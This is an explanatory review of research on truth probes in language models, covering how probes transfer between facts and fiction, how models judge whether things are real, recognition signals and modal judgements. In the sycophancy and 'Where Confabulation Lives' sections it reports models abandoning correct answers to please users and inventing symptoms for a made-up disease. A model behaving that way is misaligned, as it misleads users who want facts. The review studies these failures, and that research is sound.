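Many practical uses require a probe to judge answers that the model wrote, and these may contain other clues to correctness. Wrong answers might be longer than right ones, for example. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) removed such clues by adding the word "True" or "False" to each answer and training the probe to judge whether the added word was right. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so an answer's length could not predict whether the added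 word was right.

They fitted the probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others, using three post-trained models with 2 to 3 billion weights. The AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.74 on one test set and between 0.57 and 0.68 on the other. Ordinary probes did better on the original questions in two of the three models, but worse in five of the six transfer tests. This suggests that the ordinary probes were fitted partly to patterns specific to the original set, although the results may also differ because the two kinds of probe read different tokens.

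These were non-linear probes, small neural networks that can combine information in ways a weighted sum can't. They beat linear probes in five of the six transfer tests. By contrast, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that the two types scored within 0.01 of each other in all 12 comparisons. The added words may explain the disagreement, because Bhandari and colleagues' probe has to detect whether the word after the answer matches the answer's correctness. A weighted sum can't do this unless the model has already combined the two.

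Other changes cause larger failures. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes fitted on any one of five types of truth, including truth in fiction, also worked on the other four. But they did poorly when a model told users what they wanted to hear or was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person.

### What a successful probe shows

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about truth, at least for the kinds of statement tested, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. Similarly, a tree's rings contain information about past rainfall, but the tree doesn't use that information to grow.

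Steering has had mixed results so far. Marks and Tegmark changed how a model labelled statements, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad changed the probabilities of correct answers. But Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found that steering along a probe's direction did not correct hallucinations in any of the seven models they tested, which ranged from 117 million to 7 billion weights. This is less surprising if the models never learned the correct answers, because steering can't supply a fact that a model lacks, such as a person's birthplace.

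It is also unclear how much a probe adds to the model's own confidence. Roy and colleagues found that confidence detected errors better than probes did in every model with more than 410 million weights, by as much as 0.157 in AUROC. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that probes did better on the claims models were most confident about. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions, two types of probe beat confidence by medians of 0.18 and 0.30. The models were wrong about 39 per cent of these confident claims, so there were many errors to detect. Roy and colleagues' probes could also predict errors before the model had produced any of its answer, which is useful for warning users but gives the probes less information.

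A direction that the model uses may still represent agreement or familiarity instead of truth. To represent truth, it would also have to play the right part in the model's reasoning, which is one of the criteria philosophers have proposed for belief. That includes responding differently to claims that are true of the world and claims that are true only in a novel. The statements about cities, sums and Spanish words cannot test for this difference.

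## Statements that are true only in a story

Statements that are true only in a story, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", can help show what a truth probe has detected. A direction in a model's activations might track truth about the world, truth in a story, or familiarity. The table shows how each signal should respond to the statements about Paris, Frodo and Orrin Veltask, and to a statement about what Frodo is.

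| Statement | Signal for truth about the world | Signal for truth in a story | Signal for familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | High | No clear score | High |
| Rome is the capital of France | Low | No clear score | High |
| Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor | Low or neutral | High | High |
| Gandalf carried the One Ring to Mordor | Low or neutral | Low | High |
| Frodo is a fictional character | High | Low | High |
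| Orrin Veltask carried the Grey Lamp to Dusmere | Neutral | No clear score | Low |

Some entries say "low or neutral" because philosophers disagree about whether a statement about someone who never existed is false or neither true nor false. A model might also combine the two kinds of truth in one signal that is high whenever a statement is correct about the world it describes, real or fictional. The Paris and Frodo statements would then score high, and the Rome and Gandalf statements would score low.

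Models do seem to have an internal signal for whether a name is familiar. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compared a model's activations for real and made-up names and translated the differences back into words. "Nikola Tesla" produced "alternating", as in alternating current, while the made-up name "Helena Brandström" produced only pieces of the name, such as "Brand". But the model was about as confident when giving a height for the made-up Mount Silverhorn as for the real Mount Cook.

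### Probes that transfer to fiction

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Zhuofan Josh Ying and colleagues, tests whether a probe fitted on real facts also works on fiction. It covers five kinds of truth: empirical, definitional, logical, fictional and ethical. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 600 true and 600 false statements for each of the first four. The ethical set has 4,000 short descriptions of actions, each with a reply in which the model judges the action wrong or not wrong.

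Gemini made the false statements by adding "not", changing a number or substituting a wrong detail. For example, it changed "Steve Rogers" in "Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers" to "Tony Stark", another superhero. The researchers presented each statement as an assistant's reply to the user message "Please tell me a fact." They averaged the activations over the reply and fitted probes by logistic regression, mainly on the post-trained model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

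Probes tested on the kind of truth they were fitted on had an AUROC above 0.95. A probe fitted on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts. Ying and colleagues also report that probes transferred well between fictional statements and empirical, definitional and logical ones. So a probe fitted only on facts about chromosomes and capital cities can also classify it as true that Captain America is Steve Rogers and as false that he is Tony Stark.

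Differences in wording could explain some of this, since a language model wrote the statements. For example, if a third of the false statements contained "not" and no true ones did, a detector for that word would have an AUROC of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.5, or about 0.67. That is well short of 0.95, but there may be subtler clues. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a fuller check that fits a classifier on the wording alone and measures how well it transfers. For Marks and Tegmark's transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations, such a classifier scored 0.49, while the probes on activations scored 0.97. The same check on the fictional statements would show how much of their transfer depends on wording.

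The choice of layer also favoured transfer, because Ying and colleagues picked layer 33 for how well probes there transferred between the five kinds of truth. Poulis and colleagues found with negated statements that transfer can vary a great deal from layer to layer. The result is therefore good evidence that fact and fiction share a truth direction at some layer, but their directions may differ more at other layers.

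### What the probe is reading

A probe that tracked only truth about the world should have an AUROC of 0.5 or lower on fiction. One of the fictional pairs is "Peter Pan can fly" and "Peter Pan cannot fly". Peter Pan doesn't exist, so the denial is arguably the true statement. The probe should therefore score the denial higher, which is wrong in the story. It should also score the Steve Rogers and Tony Stark versions of another pair about equally. Familiarity doesn't explain the result well either, because the true and false versions mostly mention equally well-known things.

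The probes seem to detect whether a statement is correct according to the relevant source, which is the world for the statement about Paris and a novel for the one about Frodo. Such a probe would give the two statements similar scores, so it could not by itself separate fact from fiction.

However, the AUROC doesn't show that the scores are similar, because it compares true fictional statements only with false fictional ones. Suppose a probe scores the statement about Paris 5, Rome 2, Frodo 1 and Gandalf −2. It ranks the true statement above the false one in both the real and the fictional pair, so its AUROC is 1 on each, even though the true statement about Frodo scores lower than the false one about Rome. With a cut-off of 3, the probe would accept the statement about Paris and reject both statements about the Ring.

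Probes fitted on all the kinds of statement together provide better evidence that one direction can treat true statements about Frodo and Paris alike. The first direction that Ying and colleagues found this way was at least 85 per cent accurate on every kind. If the same cut-off between true and false applied throughout, most true fictional statements must have landed on the same side as real facts. But the researchers had labelled those fictional statements as true, which trained the probe to ignore the difference between fact and fiction. The experiment shows that a model's activations contain such a direction, though they may also contain another that separates fact from fiction.

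Asking for "a fact" also affects how the answer is understood. If someone asks a friend for a fact and hears "Peter Pan can fly", she will probably take it as a fact about the story. In García-Carpintero's terms, the friend is reporting the content of the fiction, and the report is literally true. The model may similarly process the statement as "In the story, Peter Pan can fly". If so, the probe could be tracking ordinary truth, and the model's activations would have to represent that the statement is about a story.

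Changing the request could test whether the model tracks which source is relevant. The statement about Frodo is a wrong answer to "Tell me something that really happened" but a good answer to "Tell me something that happens in a novel". If the model tracks the relevant source, the probe's score should fall after the first request and stay high after the second. If the score stays high after both, the model may only be detecting whether the parts of the statement go together in some text it has learned.

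### Shared and separate directions

Earlier researchers found that truth probes for different tasks often point in almost unrelated directions, and some concluded that models have several separate notions of truth. Ying and colleagues argue that this conclusion relied on a misleading measure of similarity. The usual measure, the cosine, is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and it gives equal weight to every number in an activation. But Llama-3.3-70B's activations contain 8,192 numbers, and nearly all the variation among the test statements lies along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining directions and still classify every statement the same way.

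The researchers therefore weighted each direction by how much the activations vary along it. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and two probes give them the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The probes' cosine is (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 2 = 0. If the two numbers vary independently across statements, with variances of 100 and 1, the weighted similarity is (100 − 1) / (100 + 1), or about 0.98. Both probes depend almost entirely on the first number, so they will classify most statements the same way. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

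*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that a probe that separates what people in a past era believed from what was false for that era is nearly at right angles to the truth probe. The angle alone doesn't establish that the two signals are separate, because the definitional probe also had a cosine near zero with the empirical probe, yet transferred almost perfectly to empirical facts. If the signals are separate, models may distinguish "correct according to a source" from "true", which would also help them handle fiction.

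Ying and colleagues looked for directions that belong to only one kind of truth. They repeatedly fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations and fitted another. They first did this with all the kinds of statement together, removing several directions common to all of them. They then removed directions shared by only some kinds, including a set common to definitional, empirical and fictional statements. Most of the remaining directions separated true from false statements well for one kind and performed close to chance on the others.

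In another test, the researchers erased everything a linear probe could use to separate true from false in one kind of statement. New probes still worked on the kinds they were fitted on and on some of the others, but failed on the rest. The researchers conclude that models have truth directions of every degree of generality, and that much of the information is in directions shared by several kinds of truth.

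A direction that works only on fiction might seem to supply the missing distinction between fact and fiction. It was fitted for a different purpose, though, which was to separate what is true in a story from what is false in it. Suppose the general truth direction and the fiction-specific one give these scores:

| Statement | General direction | Fiction-specific direction |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 0 |
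| Rome is the capital of France | −1 | 0 |
| Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor | 1 | 1 |
| Gandalf carried the One Ring to Mordor | −1 | −1 |

The fictional statements are the ones whose second score is far from zero, so the two scores together distinguish fiction from fact. A linear probe can't make this distinction. The scores for Frodo and Gandalf average zero on both directions, and so do those for Paris and Rome, so no weighted sum of the scores can put one pair above a cut-off and the other below it. A non-linear probe could, and later layers of the model might be able to as well. Actual scores may not separate this clearly, though. Accuracy near chance shows only that true and false facts are mixed along the fiction-specific direction, and they could be widely spread instead of close to zero.

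A model could more simply have a separate direction for whether a statement concerns something real. This is plausible, since *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found that models internally represent modal categories, such as whether an event is improbable or impossible. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also found that a model could separate real things from known fiction almost perfectly when asked directly. A probe could easily separate the fictional statements from the empirical ones, but this would be weak evidence for such a direction, because the two sets also differ in subject matter, with many superheroes in one and planets and chromosomes in the other. A fair test would need statements with the same subject matter, such as true and invented claims about Victorian London.

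### Steering and pretence

Ying and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect a model's answers. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the probability of the correct answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one dataset increased the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5 per cent more probable relative to the wrong one. Steering along the general direction reduced the logarithm by 0.07. Both effects were larger on questions where the model was already confident.

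Researchers may therefore be able to use the general direction to read truth from the activations, even if the model itself doesn't rely on it. Ying and colleagues suggest that it could be a mixture of more specific directions that do influence the answers. These effects are small. All the questions were about the real world, so we don't know from this experiment whether steering along the fiction-specific direction would change what a model says about Tolkien.

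Probes fitted on the five kinds of truth transferred poorly to sycophancy, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes fitted on every kind except the ethical one had an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.74 on the base model. Post-training seems to have made sycophantic answers less like other falsehoods. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) attributes the poor transfer partly to the probes learning features specific to their training data. It reports an AUROC of 0.83 on a Gemma model with a probe limited to the directions the two tasks share.

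The failure most relevant to fiction came when the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They counted its false statements as honest, because the user had asked for them. A probe that detects literal truth should rank these cases backwards, with an AUROC near 0, and a probe that detects whether the model is doing what the user expects should have an AUROC near 1. The measured AUROC was about 0.55. Storytellers also say false things that their audience expects, so a probe that works on short statements about Peter Pan may not work while a model is telling a story.

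### Counting fiction as true

*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares statements from fiction with statements that use made-up names. A 2026 version of the paper calls the method P-StaT and applies it to 21 base and post-trained models with about 3 to 72 billion weights. Most of the statements come from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's set of true, false and made-up statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. One of the made-up statements is "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Dies and colleagues added statements from known fiction, such as "Snozzberry is a type of a berry".

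The researchers first fit sAwMIL, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe, to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabel one of the other groups as true, fit the probe again and check whether it still accepts the statements that really are true. The model's activations stay the same throughout. If they keep truth well apart from fiction, counting fiction as true should do little to the probe's verdicts on real facts. The main measure is the

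retraction rate = (true statements accepted before but not after) / (true statements accepted before).

Suppose the original probe has weights (1, 0) and accepts any statement that scores above 1. It accepts a true statement with activation (2, −3), which scores 2, and rejects a fictional one with activation (0, 4), which scores 0. After the researchers relabel fiction as true and retrain the probe, the new weights might be (1, 1). The probe now accepts the fictional statement, which scores 4, but rejects the true one, which scores −1. If the original probe accepted eight true statements and the new one rejects only this one of them, the retraction rate is 12.5 per cent.

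In practice the probes changed much less than this. The table gives retraction rates calculated from the counts that Dies and colleagues report for all 21 models combined. "Noise" means random numbers with the same average and spread as real activations.

| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up names that resemble real ones | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
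| Made-up names that resemble fictional ones | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| All fictional statements | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Fictional statements that are true in the story | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| Noise | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar statements generally disturb truth judgements more than familiar fiction does. The probe results offer little support for this. For medicines, made-up names caused more retractions than fiction did, but so did noise, which has no meaning. For word meanings, the groups hardly differed. For cities, fiction caused more than twice as many retractions as made-up names. This might be because fictional cities often have real surroundings. Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants, is in the Pacific Ocean, so counting statements about it as true could interfere with judgements about real geography more than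 counting statements about the made-up city Norminsk as true does.

The 2025 version, which covered 16 models, reported that made-up statements flipped up to 40 per cent of truth judgements about word meanings, compared with at most 8.2 per cent for fiction. These figures are maximums, not averages, but the newer results suggest a much smaller difference. Some retractions may not be mistakes, since the statements that probes and models stopped judging true included "A violin is a string", which is labelled true in the data.

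The prompting experiment had much larger effects. Dies and colleagues asked the models to judge true statements by choosing one of three lettered answers, first with no context and then after a list of statements that the changed labels count as true. The table gives the median retraction rate for two subjects. For medicines, the difference between made-up names and fiction was smaller.

| Group presented as true in the prompt | Cities | Word meanings |
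|---|---|---|
| Made-up names that resemble real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Made-up names that resemble fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| All fictional statements | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional statements that are true in the story | 17% | 29% |

After reading about places like Norminsk, a typical model lost about half of its correct judgements about real cities. Fiction had a weaker but still substantial effect. The groups ranked in much the same order with shorter lists. They also did so when the baseline was a list of true statements instead of an empty context, so the content of the list mattered, and not just its presence.

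### Does familiarity explain the difference?

Fictional names often look strange, so spelling could have affected the results. Dies and colleagues controlled for this by generating made-up names with the same letter-pair frequencies as the fictional ones. In the prompting experiment, these made-up names caused at least as many retractions as the ones that resembled real names, so odd spelling doesn't explain why fiction was less disruptive.

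The researchers also estimated familiarity from the average probability a model gives the important words in a statement. A name made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.2. For cities, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct averaged 0.248 on true statements, 0.182 on fictional ones and 0.021 on made-up ones. The other models showed a similar gap between fictional and made-up statements. The measure is imperfect because a statement about a fictional city can score high just because the city is in a place with a predictable name, such as the Pacific Ocean.

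If familiarity explains stability, then stability should differ most between fiction and made-up names where familiarity differs most. The prompting results fit this prediction. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's familiarity scores for fiction are about nine times those for made-up names on cities and about eight times on word meanings, but only about twice on medicines, where the difference in retractions was also weakest. With only three subjects, this is suggestive at best. The probing results don't fit, because fiction caused more retractions than made-up names on cities, where the familiarity gap is largest.

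Dies and colleagues got different results when they repeated the experiment with a simpler probe, Marks and Tegmark's difference of averages. Made-up names caused more retractions than fiction for all three subjects, but noise caused far more than either, with rates of 40 to 79 per cent. Dies and colleagues attribute this instability to the probe rather than the models.

One pattern in those results is what we would expect if truth in a story and truth about the world share a direction. Relabelling all the fictional statements as true made this probe retract 6.0 per cent of its true statements about cities, 4.7 per cent about medicines and 11.9 per cent about words. Relabelling only the ones that are true in the story reduced these figures to 1.6, 0.1 and 2.7 per cent. In the second case, some fictional statements are labelled true and others are not, so whatever marks them as fiction largely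 cancels out, leaving the difference between right and wrong. Adding that difference barely changed the probe. Part of the drop in retractions may reflect the smaller number of relabelled statements, but the drop for medicines is too large for that to be the main reason.

In the prompting experiment, a model may recognise the cartoon that Bikini Bottom comes from and conclude that the list has no bearing on where real cities are. It has no such clue with Norminsk. On this explanation, knowing that a statement is fiction protects the model's other judgements, and familiarity matters only because a model can't recognise a story it has never seen. Lists of popular myths could help to decide between this explanation and familiarity alone, because myths are familiar but don't belong to any story. If familiarity is enough, the myths should disturb a model's judgements about as little as fiction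 does.

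## Real things, invented things and impossible events

A model must have learned that Bikini Bottom isn't real before it can discount text about the place. Researchers can test whether it has without using a probe, by asking the model about one thing at a time and checking how it would begin its answer.

### Asking whether a thing is real

The test consists of a question and the opening words of a reply, such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is". The researcher reads off the probabilities the model gives to "real" and "fictional" as the next word and calculates

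p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)).

Suppose the model gives "real" a probability of 0.06 and "fictional" a probability of 0.54, and spreads the other 0.40 over words such as "a" and "the". Then p = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.54) = 0.1, so the model is nine times as likely to answer "fictional" as "real". The formula leaves out the other words, so p compares the two answers but doesn't show how likely the model is to give either one.

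*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, by Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger, averages p over three wordings of the question and three system prompts, which are standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Reality separation is the average p for real things minus the average for fictional or made-up ones. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always answers "real" scores 0 because the two averages are equal.

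Sutradhar and Roger paired each unreal thing with a real one of the same type, so that the model couldn't succeed by treating all minerals as real and all castles as fictional. They used 24 pairs with known fiction, such as Hogwarts and Eton College, and 24 with made-up entities, such as the invented mineral orrenite and the real mineral olivine. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used a larger set of 50 real things, 49 fictional ones and 47 made-up ones, divided among people, AI systems, companies, places and objects. They also used seven wordings of the question, such as "Is X a real thing or an invented one? It's".

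The table gives scores for models as their developers released them. Further training on invented documents can lower these scores sharply. The last two rows come from linear probes instead of questions.

| Model | Method | Separation from known fiction | Separation from made-up entities | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Question | 0.992 | 0.938 | Sutradhar and Roger |
| Qwen3-14B | Question | 0.848 | 0.874 | Nutter and colleagues |
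| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Question | 0.865 | 0.780 | Nutter and colleagues |
| OLMo-3-32B Instruct | Question | – | 0.721 | Nutter and colleagues |
| OLMo-3-32B Think | Question | – | 0.348 | Nutter and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B | Probe | – | 0.300 | Nutter and colleagues |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Probe | – | 0.286 | Nutter and colleagues |

### How far to trust the scores

The two Qwen models may be closer than their scores suggest, because the studies calculate p differently. Nutter and colleagues include the full stop in each answer and adjust for length, so that a longer answer such as "made up" isn't at a disadvantage against "real". The adjustment takes the square root of the probability of a two-token answer. If "real." is 100 times as probable as "fictional.", the adjusted ratio is 10, and p falls from 0.99 to 0.91.

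Selection also raised the scores for Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B. Nutter and colleagues tried 15 wordings and kept the seven that separated real from unreal things well in both models. One rejected wording, "In truth, X is", with "real" and "not real" as the possible continuations, gave a separation of zero. Another asked directly whether X came from fiction or from the real world, and gave about 0.05. The researchers also dropped five of their 156 candidate names because Llama's scores for them fell on the wrong side of 0.5. Four of the five were made-up names that scored as real.

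These two models can therefore tell real things from unreal ones when asked with well-chosen wording, but they might do much worse with a different wording. OLMo-3-32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, was not used to select the wording, and its scores were lower. The Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, scored only 0.348. Nutter and colleagues suspect that its chat format interfered with the test, because it gave even real things an average p of 0.77.

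Another concern is that the models might rarely use either word, since "real" and its alternative together typically had less than 5 per cent of the probability with most of the seven wordings. Nutter and colleagues therefore let the models write replies freely about 120 of the names, and had another model judge whether each reply treated the thing as existing. Among the replies the judge could classify, Qwen3-14B treated real things as existing 99.7 per cent of the time, known fiction 0.9 per cent and made-up entities 1.4 per cent. The figures for Llama were 99.2, 1.7 and 11.0 per cent. On this evidence, the formula makes the models look less certain than they are.

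### What a truth probe finds

The probes gave a weaker result. Nutter and colleagues fitted them to true and false statements about cities, numbers, Spanish words and general knowledge, much as Marks and Tegmark had done. The probes transferred well between these topics, with an average AUROC of 0.95 on Qwen3-14B and 0.97 on Llama. The researchers then applied them to statements about existence, such as "Mount Everest exists in the real world" and "Mount Everest is fictional", reversing the score for statements that something is fictional. On Qwen, the average score was 0.76 for real things and 0.45 for made-up ones.

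An average of 0.45, close to the middle of the scale, may mean that the activations contain little evidence either way about a name such as Orrenhaus Labs, even though the model picks "fictional" when it has to choose. But a probe that ignored the difference between "exists" and "is fictional" would produce a similar number. If it scored both statements 0.8, the second would become 0.2 after the reversal, and the average would be 0.5. Truth probes often fail in this way on statements that contain "not", so the low separation may come partly from the probe.

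The probes did better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.84 on both models when known fiction and made-up entities were counted together. That is close to what a perfect truth probe would score, because two of the four test statements are about whether something exists "in reality, in fiction, or in legend" or in none of them. Frodo exists in fiction, so a perfect probe would give him the same scores as Mount Everest on those two. Its AUROC would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 on known fiction alone and about 0.87 with made-up entities included.

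### Unknown and unreal

A model must choose between "real" and "fictional" even if a name never appeared in its training data. An answer of "fictional" may therefore reflect good evidence that the thing doesn't exist or just a lack of information about the name.

Sutradhar and Roger's results hint at this confusion. The real things they paired with made-up entities are fairly obscure, such as the fossa, a predator from Madagascar, and Ravenglass, a village in the north of England. Qwen3-8B gave these real things an average p of 0.946, compared with 0.994 for the better-known ones in the other set. Its average for made-up entities was 0.008. Most of the difference between its two separation scores therefore comes from lower values of p for real things, rather than higher values for made-up ones.

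Not recognising something can still be good evidence that it doesn't exist. A real ocean would appear in a vast number of texts, so if the made-up name "Zathrian Ocean" never appears in a model's broad training data, it is safe to conclude that there is no such ocean. The same reasoning is much weaker for the made-up town of Harrowdeen, because many small places hardly appear in print. A model should therefore be less certain that the town doesn't exist. Yet the average score over 24 names was 0.008, so even Harrowdeen can't have scored above about 0.2.

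The results for known fiction show that the models use more than recognition. Qwen3-8B was certainly trained on text about Sherlock Holmes, but the average p for known fiction was 0.002, so p for Holmes can't have been more than about 0.06. The model must have learned something else about him, perhaps from the many texts that call him a fictional detective.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of recognition inside language models. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about each. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

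The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find the relevant directions. This is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands. For each direction, they compared how often it was active on known and unknown names. A direction that was active on 90 per cent of unknown names and 5 per cent of known ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two rates. They then chose the directions whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest. One was active on LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

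These directions track what the model can recall, so they don't directly indicate what is real. Most of the unknown entities presumably exist, since they came from a database of real players, films, cities and songs. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" direction was more active on them. Frodo, who is fictional, would count as known because a model can recall a lot about him.

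The directions also affect behaviour. When the researchers added the "unknown" direction to Gemma 2 2B's activations, the post-trained model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" direction works partly by making later layers attend less to the name, from which they normally collect information. The effects were weaker in larger models, so these directions may be only some of the signals such models use.

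Ferrando and colleagues found the directions with tools trained on the base model, but the directions still controlled when the post-trained model declined to answer. Apparently, text prediction had already produced a signal for recognition, and post-training connected it to the reply "I don't know". That signal alone can't justify the stronger claim that something doesn't exist.

### An invented disease

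Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct about the early signs of Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder, a disease they had made up. The model answered that the signs typically include unexplained headaches, migraines and facial pain. When the researchers steered it in one direction, it replied that there was no such disorder and that the name appeared to be fictional. When they steered it in the opposite direction, it described a gradual loss of movement and changes in bone shape.

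They found the direction by comparing the model's activations on questions about well-known and invented things in eight categories, including celebrities, proteins, airports and medicine. They took the activations from the last token before the model's answer. A classifier fitted only on the celebrity questions distinguished well-known from invented things in the other categories with 95.8 per cent accuracy, and steering with the direction from those questions also made the model invent less in the other categories. At moderate strengths, steering hardly affected answers about well-known things.

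The direction seems to reflect more than whether a name is familiar. Ardoin and colleagues repeated the analysis with questions that require no knowledge of the person, such as what the last letter of "Marie Curie" is. A classifier fitted on those questions did little better than chance on the original ones. The signal may therefore depend on whether the model has to recall something to answer.

In the steered reply about the disease, the model also wrote that it couldn't find any information about the condition. That would be an honest reason to answer "I don't know", but the model then denied that the disease exists. The denial was correct, but a patient with a rare disease that barely appeared in the model's training data might get the same reply, which would be wrong and possibly harmful. The study doesn't show how often this would happen, because the real things it tested were well known.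 At extreme steering strengths, the model did start to deny knowledge of real things.

Ardoin and colleagues also suggest that the direction may combine an unfamiliar topic with a tendency to be creative. If so, a model that invents a list of symptoms is acting somewhat like a novelist. It fills a gap with plausible details, but it gives them to someone who wanted facts.

Models can even agree about things that don't exist. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), Yilun Zhou and colleagues asked one model to write questions about made-up concepts in fields such as physics, and another to answer them. The second model chose the answer that the first had marked as correct far more often than chance would explain. Models trained on similar text seem to rate similar answers as plausible, so their agreement is poor evidence that a disease or a theory is real.

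### From probable to inconceivable

A reader who has never heard of a thing can also ask whether it could exist. This is how many of the children in Corriveau and colleagues' study decided that a character was pretend. *Is This Just Fantasy?*, by Michael Lepori and colleagues, tests whether language models represent the same kind of judgement. It uses four modal categories:

- Probable: chilling a drink using ice.
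- Improbable: chilling a drink using snow, which is possible but uncommon.
- Impossible: chilling a drink using fire, which breaks a law of nature.
- Inconceivable: chilling a drink using yesterday, which doesn't make sense in any world.

To find a modal difference vector, the researchers take pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether someone bakes a cake in an oven or a freezer. They record the activation at each sentence's full stop, subtract one from the other, and average the differences over many pairs. The result is the same as Marks and Tegmark's difference of averages.

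The method can then use the vector to pick which sentence in a new pair describes the more probable event. Suppose the vector is (2, 0) and the activations for the two sentences are (3, 1) and (1, 4). Their weighted sums are 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6 and 1 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 2, so the method picks the first sentence. Four categories make six possible pairings, and each pairing has its own vector.

Lepori and colleagues compared this method with the probability that a model gives to a whole sentence. A model may give "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" a higher probability than "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" because the words in the first sentence often occur together, even though it describes something impossible and the second describes something that is only unlikely. On sentences like these, the modal difference vectors were reliable and sentence probability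 was systematically wrong.

The researchers found the vectors with one collection of sentences and tested them on three others. The impossible events in the first collection broke laws of physics, but the vectors also worked on biological impossibilities, such as a person about to be born with two wings. In models with at least two billion weights, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability for every pairing the researchers could test, sometimes by a wide margin. Results for smaller models were mixed, and in those models sentence probability was better than the vectors at separating probable from inconceivable sentences.

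Models first separated inconceivable sentences from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. The order was the same from small models to large ones, from early layers to late ones, and over the training of OLMo-2-7B. Young children also have trouble with the last distinction, as when they say that an alligator under the bed is impossible. Models don't necessarily learn it the way children do, since the order may just run from large differences to small ones.

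Steering provides some early evidence that models use this information. Without steering, Gemma-2-2B completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". Steering towards the impossible produced completions such as "video game" and "snake", and steering towards the inconceivable produced "smile". Steering didn't always work. For example, one of the completions meant to be impossible was measuring furniture with a laser, which builders actually do.

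### Agreement with people

People don't always agree about what is possible, so Lepori and colleagues also tried to predict how their answers would split. They described each sentence by three numbers, its weighted sums with three of the modal difference vectors. To predict the split for one sentence, they fitted a simple statistical model to people's answers about the others. The table shows some of the predictions from Gemma-2-9B. Each number is the share of people who call the event possible.

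| Someone is about to... | People's answers | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Sentence probability barely distinguishes these events, while the vectors rank them correctly and have intermediate values where people disagree. The vectors have a slight advantage in this comparison because they supply three numbers instead of one. But three numbers from random directions, or from the main directions in which activations vary, also predicted people's answers less well than the vectors did.

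The vector that separates probable from improbable events closely followed how likely people rated the events. The vector that separates impossible from inconceivable events was related to how easily people could picture a sentence. A novelist can write about a wizard who chills a drink with fire because readers can picture it, but nobody can picture chilling a drink with yesterday.

### Why impossible events aren't the same as fictional ones

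A model that can recognise impossible events still can't use that ability to decide what is fictional. Nothing in Jane Austen's *Emma* breaks a law of nature, and most of its events are probable. Science fiction has also described things before they existed. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* in 1914, three decades before anyone built one. A reader might have judged the bombs impossible in 1914 and would judge them possible now, but the novel is still fiction.

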